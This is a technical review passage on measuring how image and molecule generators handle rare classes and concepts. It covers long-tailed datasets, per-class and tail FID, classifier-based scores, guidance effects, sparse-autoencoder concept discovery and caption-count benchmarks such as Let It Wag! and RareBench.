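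Some recent evaluations also count substructures. For *FlowMol3*, Dunn and Koes use two published lists of functional groups that drug chemists try to avoid because they are unstable, toxic or likely to mislead laboratory tests. They calculate the average number of occurrences of each group per molecule, then sum the absolute differences between the training and generated molecules. Omitting a group adds its training frequency to the sum, so this measure discounts rare patterns much less than FCD does. However, a modest error on a common group can still outweigh the complete loss of several rare ones.

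Dunn and Koes also look up how often each generated ring system occurs in ChEMBL. This can reveal generated rings that are absent from ChEMBL, but to find the rings that the generator never makes, they would have to search the generated molecules for each ring in ChEMBL.

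## Image generators on rare classes and objects

Researchers testing a molecule generator have to choose which substructures to count, whereas labelled photographs are already sorted into classes. A class-conditional generator learns from these labels and can make images of any class, so an evaluator can request as many images of a rare class as needed. The images can still show the wrong class or all look alike.

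### Long-tailed training sets

The classes in well-known photo collections are similar in size, so researchers create rare classes by discarding images. *Large-Scale Long-Tailed Recognition in an Open World* (2019) did this with ImageNet's 1,000 classes to make ImageNet-LT. Its class sizes follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few values are large and most are small. The classes range from 5 to 1,280 images, with about 115,800 images in total. The test set stayed balanced, so each rare class counts as much as a common one.

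The same paper set the thresholds that most later work uses. Many-shot classes have more than 100 training images, medium-shot classes have 20 to 100, and few-shot classes have fewer than 20. According to *Long-Tailed Recognition Using Class-Balanced Experts* (2020), ImageNet-LT has 391 many-shot, 473 medium-shot and 136 few-shot classes. *LIFT+* (2025) still uses these groups.

CIFAR-100-LT starts from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of 500 small training images. If M is the original class size and K the number of classes, class number y keeps

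M · ρ^(−(y−1)/(K−1))

images. The imbalance ratio ρ is the size of the largest class divided by that of the smallest. With ρ = 100, the first class keeps 500 images, the fiftieth 51 and the last 5. By the usual cut points, that gives 35 many-shot, 35 medium-shot and 30 few-shot classes. With ρ = 10, another common choice, the smallest class still has 50 images, so there are no few-shot classes at all.

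Some papers invert the ratio, writing 0.01 instead of 100. *CORAL* (2025), a method for training diffusion models on class-imbalanced data, also uses 0.001. On CIFAR-100, that ratio would leave half an image in the smallest class, so the results would depend on how the researchers round.

Chen, Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Conditional—Unconditional Alignment for Long-tailed Diffusion Model*, used the same exponential recipe for TinyImageNet-LT, which has 200 classes, and for their own version of ImageNet-LT. (This Chen is not the one who designed ZID.) With a ratio of 100, their ImageNet-LT has 13 images in its smallest class and should have about 280,000 in total, more than twice as many as the 2019 version. Scores on the two versions of ImageNet-LT are therefore not comparable.

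They also define the tail differently, as the smallest third of the classes. In their ImageNet-LT, this tail includes classes with up to about 60 images, and most of its classes would be medium-shot by the 2019 cut points.

### FID for one class at a time

Overall FID gives a rare class little weight. Per-class FID compares several thousand generated images of one class with the real images of that class. Averaging the scores over all classes gives each class equal weight.

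If the per-class scores are averaged with equal weight, the penalty for generating a class poorly no longer depends on the square of that class's share of the images. If the score for one of 1,000 classes worsens by 100 points, the mean rises by 0.1, whether the class has 5 training images or 1,280.

However, each class has few reference images, only 50 in ImageNet's validation set. Inception describes each image with 2,048 features, but 50 images can vary along at most 49 directions in that space. The real images therefore appear to have no variety in most directions, and FID gives a worse score to a generator that has any there.

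When a class has few real images, FID can rate a generator that always returns the same image above a perfect one. As a toy example, suppose the images of a class vary independently along all 2,048 features, with a variance of 1 in each, and the evaluator has 50 real images. A perfect generator would have an FID of about 3,500. A generator that always returned the same image, with exactly average features, would have an FID of about 2,090, which is much better because lower scores are better. Real features are correlated, so they vary along fewer independent directions, but in this setup the collapsed generator scores better whenever there are more than about 190 such directions. Averaging over many classes reduces the noise in the score but does not remove this bias, because it has the same sign in every class.

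In *NoisyTwins*, Rangwani, Bansal and colleagues (2023) report a case where FID favoured the generator that produced worse images of rare classes. They trained two versions of StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network (GAN), on ImageNet-LT. Both versions added random noise to the numbers that represent each class, and the full version also had a training objective intended to keep the images of each class varied. In the samples they inspected, the noise-only version confused tail classes and produced nearly identical images within them, while the full version produced varied images of the right class. Yet the noise-only version had the better mean per-class FID, at 243.88 against 257.29.

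With CLIP features instead of Inception features, the order was reversed, with the noise-only version scoring 41.20 and the full version 39.74. Rangwani and colleagues blame Inception's features, which other work had already shown to respond to irrelevant details. The small reference sets may also have contributed. Common versions of CLIP have only 512 or 768 features, so switching to CLIP would also reduce the bias from small sets. Recall was also higher for the full version, at 0.49 against 0.33.

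The same paper reports a more extreme failure of overall FID. On CIFAR10-LT with an imbalance ratio of 100, a GAN trained with the D2D-CE loss ignored the tail classes, drawing cars when asked for trucks and airplanes when asked for ships. Its overall FID was 19.97, far better than the 31.73 of the baseline GAN, which did attempt the tail classes but produced little variety in them. The per-class score with CLIP features was 11.35 for the D2D-CE GAN and 11.59 for the baseline. Rangwani and colleagues take this as proof that their score detects class confusion. The score removes most of the false advantage but still ranks the D2D-CE GAN slightly ahead.

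### Overall FID and tail FID

Chen and colleagues avoid tiny reference sets by computing a single FID, the tail FID, over all the images in the smallest third of the classes. This estimate is steadier, but it has a milder form of the original problem, since one missing class out of 66 is a small share of the sample.

They compare five ways of training SiT on their ImageNet-LT:

- SiT is the standard model.
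- CBDM adds a loss that pushes the model towards treating all classes equally.
- REPA trains the model's internal features to match those of an existing vision network.
- Dispersive Loss pushes the internal features of different images apart.
- CCUA is their own method. It pushes images apart when the model works without a class label, then pulls the labelled predictions towards the unlabelled ones in the early, noisy steps of generation. Rare classes can then borrow general image structure from common ones.

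| Method | Overall FID, 700,000 steps | Tail FID, 700,000 steps | Overall FID, 900,000 steps | Tail FID, 900,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiT | 21.2 | 35.4 | 19.9 | 33.9 |
| CBDM | 20.9 | 35.5 | 19.4 | 32.7 |
| REPA | 19.7 | 36.9 | 18.1 | 33.8 |
| Dispersive Loss | 21.3 | 35.9 | 19.7 | 34.1 |
| CCUA | 16.3 | 24.5 | 15.1 | 22.5 |

The overall and tail scores rank REPA differently. After 700,000 steps, REPA is better than standard SiT overall but worse on the tail. After 900,000 steps, it beats CBDM by 1.3 points overall but loses to it by 1.1 on the tail. REPA's early tail advantage over SiT seems to have faded, from 4.3 points after 250,000 steps to 1.9 after 450,000, while its overall advantage remained.

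Each score comes from a single training run. The gaps are 3% to 7% of the scores. Dufour and colleagues consider gaps of 2% inconclusive, but their threshold applies to overall FID, and tail FID is probably noisier. These reversals are therefore weak evidence about REPA itself, but they do show that overall FID can hide what happens in the tail.

CCUA's gains are much too large to be noise, but they come only partly from its new losses. CCUA also trains on images from rare classes more often. On TinyImageNet-LT, this resampling alone lowered the tail FID of a standard diffusion model from 40.1 to 33.6. The new losses alone lowered it to 37.9, and the combination lowered it to 30.4. On ImageNet-LT, resampling alone accounted for 3.2 points of the 4.8-point improvement in overall FID after 900,000 steps.

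Tail FID is hard to interpret without a baseline. On TinyImageNet-LT, the standard diffusion model had an FID of 21.3 on the head, 33.3 on the middle classes, 40.1 on the tail and 18.7 overall. The overall score is lower than all three group scores, probably because each group has fewer images and FID is higher for small samples. Even a perfect generator would therefore have a higher FID on the tail than overall.

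Chen and colleagues do provide a suitable control, the same kind of diffusion model trained on the original balanced datasets and scored in the same way.

| Dataset | Overall FID, balanced training | Overall FID, long-tailed training | Tail FID, balanced training | Tail FID, long-tailed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.90 | 5.93 | 6.27 | 12.25 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5.15 | 6.95 | 8.97 | 17.45 |
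| TinyImageNet | 15.7 | 18.7 | 25.6 | 40.1 |

Long-tailed training raised overall FID by 1 to 3 points and tail FID by 6 to 14.5, about five times as much. On TinyImageNet, nearly half of the gap between the tail and overall scores existed even with balanced training. The long-tailed sets are several times smaller than the balanced ones, so part of the remaining increase may come from having less data.

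### Heavy-tailed priors and heavy-tailed noise

Two other recent approaches change the random numbers from which a generator starts. *Heavy-Tailed Class-Conditional Priors for Long-Tailed Generative Modeling* (Bouayed, Deslauriers-Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) does this for variational autoencoders (VAEs), which compress each image into a short code and learn to rebuild the image from it. A VAE generates an image from a random code drawn from a fixed distribution, called the prior. Bouayed and colleagues argue that a shared prior gives common classes most of the space for codes. Their model gives every class its own region of equal weight, with a Student's t-distribution, which produces values far from the centre more often than a Gaussian does.

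On CIFAR100-LT with a ratio of 100, their model had an FID of 103.25, against 114.88 for a VAE with a separate Gaussian for each class. On SVHN-LT, a long-tailed collection of house-number photographs, the advantage disappeared when the ratio fell below about 5.

Overall FID was a poor measure of the effects of class imbalance in these tests. On CIFAR-100, the new model scored worse when trained on balanced data (112.37) than on data where the rarest class had a hundredth as many images as the most common (103.25). The standard VAEs scored about the same on both kinds of data. With FIDs this high, the general quality of the images probably affected the scores more than the rare classes did.

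Bouayed and colleagues therefore also report precision and recall for each class. On CIFAR100-LT, the VAE with Gaussian priors often had high precision and almost no recall, meaning its images looked real but covered little of the variation within the class. The new model had higher recall and slightly lower precision. The paper does not include a combined score for the rare classes.

Other researchers have replaced the Gaussian noise in diffusion models with heavy-tailed noise, partly hoping to recover rare classes. Cherkaoui, Halconruy and Ocello tested this in *Do Heavy Tails Help Diffusion?* (2026), using CIFAR100-LT with an imbalance ratio of 10. They labelled the generated images with a classifier and computed two scores. The first is the share of generated images with rare labels, after a quality filter, relative to the share in real test images. The second is the total variation distance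 between the generated and real class frequencies.

| Model | Noise | Rare-class recovery | Total variation in class frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | Gaussian | 56.3% | 59.4 points |
| DDIM | Gaussian | 46.5% | 56.2 points |
| Linear flow | Gaussian | 21.1% | 64.6 points |
| DLPM | Heavy-tailed | 11.3% | 82.4 points |
| t-EDM | Heavy-tailed | 5.6% | 80.1 points |

The heavy-tailed models did worst on both scores. Cherkaoui and colleagues offer a theoretical reason. In DLPM, the gap between the fully noised data and the random noise from which generation starts shrinks exponentially with the number of steps, but the network's errors add up over those steps and can outweigh that gain. They also distinguish rare classes from rare extreme values, such as very heavy rainfall. Heavy-tailed noise resembles the extreme values.

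The experiment used small networks and one random seed. Even the best of the five models was off by 56 points in its class frequencies, so all of them got the common classes badly wrong too. The results are reasonable evidence against assuming that heavy-tailed noise helps, but they provide little evidence about how large diffusion models handle rare classes.

Stronger models can have smaller but persistent errors in class frequency. *When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?* (2026) found that a diffusion model consistently over-produced some classes and under-produced others. The imbalance was roughly 10% to 15% with a fine sampler and about twice that with 256 sampling steps. Increasing to 512 steps reduced it, but 1,024 steps gave no further improvement. Some of the error therefore comes from the trained network and some from the sampling procedure, so evaluators should compare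 class frequencies at the same number of steps.

### Finding missing objects and failed classes

Two papers from 2019 looked for specific failures in images instead of scoring whole distributions. In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau and colleagues ran a segmentation network, which assigns each pixel to a type of object, on real and generated scenes and compared how much of the picture each type covered. A GAN trained on photographs of churches left out people, cars and fences.

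A segmentation network might also fail to recognise a badly drawn person, so its results alone cannot show whether the GAN left people out or drew them badly. Bau and colleagues therefore took real photographs and searched for the closest images that the GAN could produce. Where an object was missing from these reconstructions, the GAN had usually filled in the scene without it rather than distorting it.

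Their method does not need class labels for whole images, and it can detect that an object is missing even when the scene's main subject is correct. It is limited to object types that the segmentation network can recognize.

In *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, Ravuri and Vinyals (2019) replaced every ImageNet training image with a generated image of the same class, trained a standard image classifier on the result, and tested it on real photographs. If the generated images had the same distribution as the real ones, the classifier should do about as well as one trained on real data.

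BigGAN-deep was one of the best GANs at the time. HAM builds an image piece by piece, and VQ-VAE-2 first compresses the image into a grid of codes. The table shows how often the classifier's first guess was right.

| Training images | Resolution | Accuracy on real photographs | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 128 × 128 | 68.82% | 1.61 |
| BigGAN-deep | 128 × 128 | 40.64% | 4.22 |
| HAM | 128 × 128 | 54.05% | 46.05 |
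| Real | 256 × 256 | 73.09% | 2.47 |
| BigGAN-deep | 256 × 256 | 42.65% | 11.78 |
| VQ-VAE-2 | 256 × 256 | 54.83% | 38.05 |

BigGAN-deep had a much better FID than HAM and VQ-VAE-2, but classifiers trained on its images were much less accurate than those trained on theirs. Ravuri and Vinyals also calculated the accuracy for each class and found that BigGAN-deep and VQ-VAE-2 had failed to capture some classes, which nobody had reported before. ImageNet's classes are of similar size, so rarity can't explain these failures. Some patterns, such as rings in molecules, are hard to generate even when they are common.

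According to the paper's own results at the higher resolution, accuracy for BigGAN-deep fell by 41.6% for the first guess and 27.9% for the top five guesses. Both are relative changes, and the first-guess accuracy fell by 30 percentage points. The paper's abstract swaps the two percentages, and *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021), a survey that helped to establish the score, repeats the error.

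Ravuri and Vinyals also describe limits of the score. A generator that memorised the training set would score as well as real data. So would one that mixed realistic images with obvious noise, since the noise need not confuse the classifier about real photographs.

Later work has used the same idea to test whether generated images help with a rare class. *An Optimization Framework for Denoising Generation* (2026) trained a classifier on 1,000 photographs of dogs and 100 of cats. The classifier recognised 11.8% of the cats in a balanced test set. Repeating the 100 cats until there were 1,000 raised this to 13.6%, and adding 900 cats from a diffusion model trained on the same 100 photographs raised it to 26.2%. With cats from the paper's own generator, whose network does not receive the noise level as an input, the classifier recognised 38.8%.

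Generated images therefore helped in a way that repetition did not, but even with the best of them the classifier still mistook most cats for dogs. A check for similarity to the training photographs flagged 47.1% of the diffusion model's cats and 23.6% of the other generator's, so copying may explain much of the difference between the two generators.

### Guidance and truncation

A generator can also lose rare images because of how people sample from it. Classifier guidance uses a second network that estimates the probability p(y|x) that an image x belongs to class y. At every step of generation, the sampler moves the image in the direction that raises this probability. With guidance strength s, the sampler aims for the distribution

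p(x|y) · p(y|x)^s

which is the original distribution for the class multiplied by a power of the classifier's confidence.

Suppose 1% of the truck images that a model would produce without guidance show an unusual kind of truck. The classifier gives these images a 0.5 probability of being trucks and gives ordinary trucks 0.95. With a guidance scale of s = 1, the unusual kind falls to 0.53% of the output, with s = 2 to 0.28%, and with s = 4 to 0.08%. The model can still generate the unusual truck at s = 4, but nearly half of all samples of 1,000 images would contain none.

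Most current generators use classifier-free guidance, which needs no second network. Training sometimes omits an image's label, so the model learns to make predictions with and without one. The sampler then exaggerates the difference between the two predictions, which also favours images typical of the label.

Truncation is the equivalent for GANs. A GAN turns a list of random numbers, usually drawn from a Gaussian, into an image. Truncation redraws any number that is too far from zero, so the images come from the part of the input space that training sampled most often. With a cutoff of 1.5, about 13% of the numbers need redrawing, and with a cutoff of 0.5, about 62% do. The images usually look cleaner and vary less.

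Generated images with little variety can still be useful as extra training data. Ravuri and Vinyals found that adding low-diversity BigGAN-deep images to the real training set improved the classifier's top-five accuracy by 0.2%, while adding any other generated images lowered it. The real photographs presumably supplied the variety that the generated ones lacked.

Singh, Verma and Ojha (2026), in *Enhanced Low-Density Region Exploration in Classifier-Guided Diffusion Models*, tried to reverse the effect of guidance without retraining. Their sampler moves away from images the classifier is confident about, and a second form of guidance, applied to the model's current estimate of the finished image, keeps the result realistic. Strengthening the first raises recall but makes the images less realistic, and strengthening the second does the opposite. Images that a classifier labels with low confidence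 are not always rare in the real data, since some may just be badly drawn.

Guidance also complicates the long-tail results above. Chen and colleagues scored all their ImageNet-LT models at a guidance strength of 7.5. After 900,000 steps, recall was between 16% and 19% for all five methods, and CCUA's was slightly lower than standard SiT's (17.3% against 18.6%), although its tail FID was far better. They did not publish scores without guidance, so it is unclear how much variety was lost in training and how much in guided sampling. On the smaller datasets, they tuned the guidance strength separately for each method. If they tuned it for overall FID, the chosen strength may have reduced variety in the rare classes, since FID can be at its best when the images are less varied than real ones.

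## Finding rare concepts in images without class labels

Most images have no labels for specific concepts such as a bird feeder or a blank margin on a document. An evaluator who wants a score for each frequency group therefore first has to find out which concepts the images contain and how common each one is. Researchers have compiled this information from the internal features of neural networks and from the captions that accompany web images.

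### How a sparse autoencoder lists concepts

A vision network such as DINOv2 turns an image into lists of numbers, but no single number stands for "dog" or "grass". Each concept affects many numbers at once, and each number responds to many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second, much smaller network that tries to separate them. Its encoder turns a list of features a into a far longer list z, nearly all of whose entries must be zero. Its decoder holds one fixed direction d for each entry and rebuilds the original features as a weighted sum:

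a ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Training minimises the squared difference between the two sides. Since the decoder can use only a few directions at a time, this difference is smallest when each direction stands for something that recurs in many images, such as striped fur.

To find out what an entry means, researchers look at the images in which it is largest. The concept's support is the share of images in which the entry is above zero. An evaluator can then rank thousands of concepts by support and split them into head, torso and tail.

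### Concepts that generators suppress

Bohacek, Fel and colleagues used this method in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained an autoencoder with 32,000 entries on the DINOv2 features of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. DINOv2 describes each image with 261 lists of numbers, nearly all of which cover one small patch each. The autoencoder could use at most five entries per list. Ordinary autoencoders can learn quite different concepts when trained with different random seeds. To prevent this, the researchers required each entry's direction to be a weighted average of real feature lists.

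They then drew 10,000 images with captions from LAION, a huge collection of image–caption pairs from the web. They gave the captions to four text-to-image generators (Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky), which made one image per caption. For each concept they compared its average activation (the size of its entry) in the generated images with that in the real ones:

δ = 1 / (1 + exp(average in real images − average in generated images))

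A δ of 0.5 means the averages are equal. Bohacek and colleagues call a concept suppressed if δ is below 0.1 and exaggerated if δ is above 0.9.

All four generators erred more towards suppression. The skewness of δ, which is negative when the longer tail lies on the suppressed side, was −0.54 for Stable Diffusion 2.1, −0.40 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and PixArt, and −0.23 for Kandinsky. The two Stable Diffusion versions made similar errors, with a correlation of 0.82 between their δ values. Stable Diffusion 1.5 had a correlation of only 0.41 with PixArt and 0.46 with Kandinsky. None of the generators reproduced the solid white areas of documents, only Kandinsky lost pans, and all four exaggerated the shadows under animals.

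With the formula as published, though, δ barely changes when a generator loses a rare concept. Suppose a concept occurs in 1% of real images, with an activation of 10 in each, about the highest value the paper mentions. Its average activation over all real images is 0.1, so a generator that never produces it gets a δ of 0.475, compared with 0.5 for a perfect generator. For δ to fall below 0.1, the averages for real and generated images must differ by about 2.2, so the concept would have to occur in at least 22% of real images. The paper also proves a bound on the sampling error of δ. Once a stray factor of 2 is removed, the bound for a single concept, with 10,000 images and activations between 0 and 10, is about 0.05, twice the change caused by losing the 1% concept.

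The suppressed concepts in the paper include bird feeders and DVDs, which surely appear in fewer than a fifth of web images, so Bohacek and colleagues probably rescaled the activations first. Their appendix mentions a normalisation step but does not define it. Dividing the generated share by the sum of the generated and real shares would avoid the problem, because this ratio of supports is 0 for any concept missing from the generated images, however rare it is.

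They also checked whether rare concepts have larger errors. For each concept, they counted the real images in which it was active and plotted this count against the size of the error. Frequent concepts had small errors, and rare ones, especially suppressed ones, had large errors. They reported no correlation coefficient, so the strength of the relation is unknown. They also used a steeper curve here than in the main histograms, with a temperature of 0.4 instead of 0.8. If the temperature divides the gap between the averages, as it usually does, a gap of 1 gives a δ of 0.22 in the histograms and 0.08 in this analysis.

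Part of the same pattern would arise by chance, because the frequency of a rare concept varies proportionally more from sample to sample. Comparing two sets of real photographs would show how much of the error is due to chance, but the study does not include this comparison.

The best evidence that some of the blindspots are real comes from a follow-up test. ChatGPT-4o wrote 50 prompts for a suppressed concept, each generator made five images per prompt, and the researchers inspected the images by hand. Kandinsky could not draw a bird feeder but Stable Diffusion 1.5 could, and the reverse was true for glossy DVDs, as the δ values had predicted. This rules out the explanation that the original captions never mentioned these objects, but only for two concepts out of 32,000.

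Some of the suppression may also come from the sampling settings. Stable Diffusion and PixArt ran at a guidance strength of 7.5 and Kandinsky at 4.0, and stronger guidance favours typical images. Kandinsky had the least skewed errors, which is consistent with this, but it also differs from the others in many other ways. All the images were 512 pixels wide, although the PixArt version tested was made for 1,024.

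### Rare attributes inside the generator

*RAIGen* (Sreelatha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies an autoencoder to the generator's internal features. It works on one prompt at a time, such as "a photo of a doctor", and looks for attributes that the generator represents internally but rarely includes in its images. It uses no reference sample of real images.

They generated 5,000 images for each prompt, recorded the features at the narrowest point of the generator's network, and trained a Matryoshka autoencoder on them. Its first 2,048 entries must be able to rebuild the features without the rest, which pushes them towards broad concepts, and the other 18,432 add detail. An ordinary autoencoder split concepts too finely. In one case it had separate entries for the left and right eyes, and both looked like rare attributes.

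The score for each entry combines two signals. The first is its frequency ν, the share of images in which it is active. The second is its distinctiveness d. To compute d, the researchers average the CLIP features of the images, weighted by how active the entry is in each, and measure how far this average lies from the average of all the images. After rescaling both to run from 0 to 1, they rank entries by

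d × (1 − ν)

so that the highest scores go to entries that are rarely active and stand for something unlike the typical image. They drop near-duplicates, and GPT-5.2 then names what is left.

To test whether a low ν indicates a rare concept, Sreelatha and colleagues created artificial data with known features, some common and some very rare. They trained an autoencoder on the data and paired each learned entry with the true feature it resembled most. Over 20 random seeds, the rank correlation between an entry's frequency and that of its true feature averaged 0.991. The least active entries also matched the rarest features far more often than randomly chosen entries did. The test shows that the frequencies are accurate when the autoencoder has learned the features, but it gives little information about features the autoencoder failed to learn.

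Real images gave a much worse result. The researchers compared three ways of choosing the top entries for doctors in SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion.

| Entries ranked by | Share with no identifiable meaning | Average share of images that show the attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Low frequency only | 62.5% | 8.0% |
| Distinctiveness only | 10% | 25.7% |
| Both | 20% | 15.0% |

The annotating model could not name a meaning for most of the least frequent entries. Some were dead or responded to incidental details. An evaluator who took the least frequent tenth of autoencoder entries as the tail would therefore mostly be scoring noise. Ranking by frequency did find the rarest attributes when its entries were interpretable. These numbers rest on about ten entries per row. The row with 62.5% suggests eight, since no whole number out of ten gives that share. On nine further prompts, 70% to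 100% of the entries picked by the combined score were interpretable.

The attributes that RAIGen finds are not very rare. Two vision-language models checked the generated images and found the average attribute in 20.5% of Stable Diffusion 1.4's images of professions and 19.4% of SDXL's. In a study with 25 people, each participant looked at ten images of a profession and counted how many showed each attribute. The averages ran from 0.7 of ten for chief executives to 2.6 for sheriffs. Most of these attributes would be above the 10% threshold that Yamada and Sugiyama set for subgraphs. A simpler method, which grouped the images by their CLIP features and took the smallest groups, found even more common attributes. Over six professions they appeared in 44% of images, against 18% for RAIGen. (The paper gives the first average as 37%, which does not match its own figures for the six.)

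Sreelatha and colleagues also used the method to compare generators. They pooled the attributes of doctors that it had found in Stable Diffusion 1.4, 2.1 and SDXL, generated 1,000 images with each model, and had a vision-language model check every image for every attribute. Version 1.4 produced few female or Black doctors, and version 2.1 partly corrected this. SDXL produced too many beards. It also almost entirely replaced the sepia tones, vintage clothing and outdoor settings of version 1.4 with a standard clinical office. In FLUX.1-schnell, which uses a different architecture, the attributes appeared in 11% of images, but more of the high-scoring entries were uninterpretable.

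The autoencoder can supply the strata, but showing that an attribute is rarer than it should be still requires a reference sample of real images. For example, one of the discovered attributes, "doctor in a framed portrait", is presumably rare in real photographs too.

### Concepts that the autoencoder never learns

An autoencoder has trouble learning rare concepts, as do the generators it is meant to check. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) shows that if a concept is active with probability ρ, the average training signal for its direction is proportional to ρ. A concept that appears in one input out of a thousand therefore gets a hundredth of the signal of a concept that appears in one out of ten. The paper corrects for this by dividing the signal by ρ. On artificial data with 16,384 known features, an autoencoder trained this way recovered the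 features better, and with fewer updates, than the standard methods did.

Earlier work on language models found that bigger autoencoders also find rarer concepts, but for images, chance matches can inflate a large dictionary's score. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared dictionary entries with concepts that people had marked in photographs of birds and everyday scenes. The match improved as the dictionary grew, even for an untrained autoencoder, because more entries give more chances of a lucky match. After subtracting the untrained autoencoder's score, one type of autoencoder did best at 512 entries, while another kept improving up to 2,048. How well an entry matched also depended on how often the concept appeared in the data.

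*Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (2025) finds that an autoencoder merges or ignores some concepts if it can use fewer entries at once than there are concepts present. The blindspots study allowed five entries per patch. Its dictionary also came from ImageNet, but the images it compared came from LAION. Web images include many product shots, posters and screenshots, and a concept that appears only in those may have no entry of its own. If generated images lacked that concept, the method would miss the gap or attribute it to a similar concept. Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses concepts that DINOv2 or the autoencoder represents poorly, and that 10,000 images may be too few for the rarest concepts.

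RAIGen has a similar gap. Its developers asked a language model to suggest attributes that people would expect to be under-represented, such as Hispanic teachers. The suggested attributes appeared in only 2.1% of the images of professions, about a tenth of the share for RAIGen's own discoveries. They conclude that the generator does not encode these concepts. That may be true of some, but a generator can encode a concept and still draw it in only 2% of images. The test does show that the autoencoder missed the rarest attributes on the list.

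The share of RAIGen's top entries that were interpretable rose from 10% with 100 images of doctors to 50% with 1,000 and 80% with 5,000, but doubling to 10,000 raised it only to 90%. An attribute found in 0.1% of images appears only about five times in 5,000, which is very little to learn a concept from.

The names can also be wrong. In the blindspots study, ChatGPT-4o was given an image of a ring on a wooden surface, with a heatmap over the wood, the area that had activated the entry. It described the ring. Longer explanations of the heatmap did not help, and ChatGPT gave the right answer only when the researchers blacked out everything except the active area. Automatic names therefore need checking against the images, especially for rare concepts, which appear in few images.

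### Counting concepts in captions

Captions offer a more direct method because they already contain words. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) collected 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets and counted them in five collections of training data, which ranged from 3 million to about 400 million image–caption pairs. They counted a pair for a concept only if the caption contained the concept's words and an image-tagging model found the concept in the picture.

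They then compared these counts with the accuracy of CLIP models, which classify an image by finding the class name that matches it best. The table covers three models with the same architecture, each trained on a different dataset.

| Training collection | Never counted | 1–10 times | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-3M | 4% | 12% | 17% | 27% | 39% |
| CC-12M | 16% | 26% | 32% | 46% | 57% |
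| LAION-400M | 52% | 52% | 57% | 61% | 71% |

Accuracy rises by a roughly constant amount each time the count grows tenfold. Udandarao and colleagues found the same kind of relation for 24 text-to-image models, but their main measure was an automatic rating of how attractive the images look, so a good-looking picture of the wrong bird would also score well.

In the first column of the table, the LAION model correctly classified 52% of the images of concepts with a count of zero in its training data, the same share as for concepts counted up to ten times. Some of this may be real generalisation, but the counting method misses any picture whose caption does not name the concept, and there are probably many of those among the 400 million pairs. A zero count is therefore weak evidence that the model never saw the concept.

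Udandarao and colleagues found that the image and caption had no concept in common in 5% of LAION-400M's pairs and 36% of those in YFCC-15M, a collection of Flickr photographs. Checking 200 pairs from each by hand gave similar figures, 7% and 40.5%. These figures include only complete mismatches. If a caption mentions the dog in a picture but not the fence, the pair counts as aligned and the fence goes uncounted. Counts can also be too high. A search for "watch" or "fly" finds several meanings of the word, and a search for a two-word concept accepts any caption that contains both words, even far apart.

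### Let It Wag! and RareBench

Udandarao and colleagues used the counts to pick the 290 least frequent concepts, including eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird, and collected 130,000 photographs of them from the web for a test set called "Let It Wag!". All 40 CLIP models they tested did worse on it than on ImageNet. The paper's text reports drops of up to 20 percentage points, but its full results include much larger ones. OpenAI's largest CLIP model in the test scored 45.3% on the new set, compared with 75.5% on ImageNet. The best model scored 71.9%, compared with 83.4%, so the gap shrinks as models improve.

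The evidence for image generators is more limited. The researchers generated four images of each concept with each of three models, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 2 and Dreamlike Photoreal. For the 25 rarest concepts and 25 frequent ones, they matched each generated image to the most similar real photograph in a gallery with 100 photographs per concept. The photograph showed the right concept less often for the rare group, by 13 percentage points for SDXL, 11 for Stable Diffusion 2 and 8 for Dreamlike Photoreal. Each group had only 100 generated images per model, so the standard error of such a gap can be as high as 7 points, and more if the four images of a concept tend to succeed or fail together. Rare concepts are also often single species or aircraft models, which are easy to confuse even in real photographs. Using real photographs as queries would have shown how much of the gap comes from this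 confusion.

RareBench tests rare combinations instead of rare objects. Park, Kim and colleagues (2024) wrote its 320 prompts with the help of GPT in *Rare-to-Frequent*. The prompts include "a hairy frog" and "a banana-shaped apple", and there are 40 in each of eight categories. GPT-4o and human raters scored how well each image matched its prompt. The table shows scores averaged over the eight categories.

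| Generator | GPT-4o's score | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 33.9 | 39.8 |
| SDXL | 52.0 | 50.2 |
| FLUX.1-schnell | 57.9 | 63.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 61.5 | 67.0 |
| R2F (with Stable Diffusion 3) | 75.7 | 73.7 |

R2F, the researchers' own method, uses a language model to replace the rare combination with a related, more common one, such as "hairy animal" for "hairy frog". The generator alternates between the two prompts in the early steps, then finishes with the original. The improvement suggests that Stable Diffusion 3 could already draw many of these rare combinations but that ordinary sampling failed to produce them. A low score on a rare prompt therefore doesn't prove that the generator lacks the concept.

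Park and colleagues judged the rarity of RareBench's prompts by asking GPT-4 whether each contained a rare concept, not by counting occurrences. GPT-4 said yes for 98.1% of them, compared with 17.4% for an older benchmark, T2I-CompBench. Stable Diffusion 3 averages about 84 on T2I-CompBench when scored by GPT-4o, but the two benchmarks' prompts differ in more than rarity. Another test in the same paper isolates rarity better. It combined "flower-patterned" with various animals, and accuracy fell as the animal's name became rarer in LAION-400M's captions, although the count is for the animal and not for the combination.

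Later work still finds these failures. *Rare Concept Generation via Counterfactual Inference in Diffusion Models* uses RareBench with Stable Diffusion 3.5 and adds tests of style and scene. *ADAPT* (2026) reports that R2F's images vary a lot because GPT-4o's suggestions vary, so small differences on the benchmark are hard to trust. *DCR* (2026) describes how generators turn a snowy beach or a rainbow at night into something more common.

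Every method in this section that counts concepts one at a time can miss errors in how concepts are combined. Malakouti and Kovashka (2025), in *Role Bias in Diffusion Models*, asked generators for a mouse chasing a cat and got a cat chasing a mouse. "Mouse", "cat" and "chasing" would all be common in a caption count, and an autoencoder would probably find the same concepts in both images. To record this failure among the rare patterns, an evaluator has to count "mouse chasing a cat" as a separate pattern.

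## Choosing strata and reading them together

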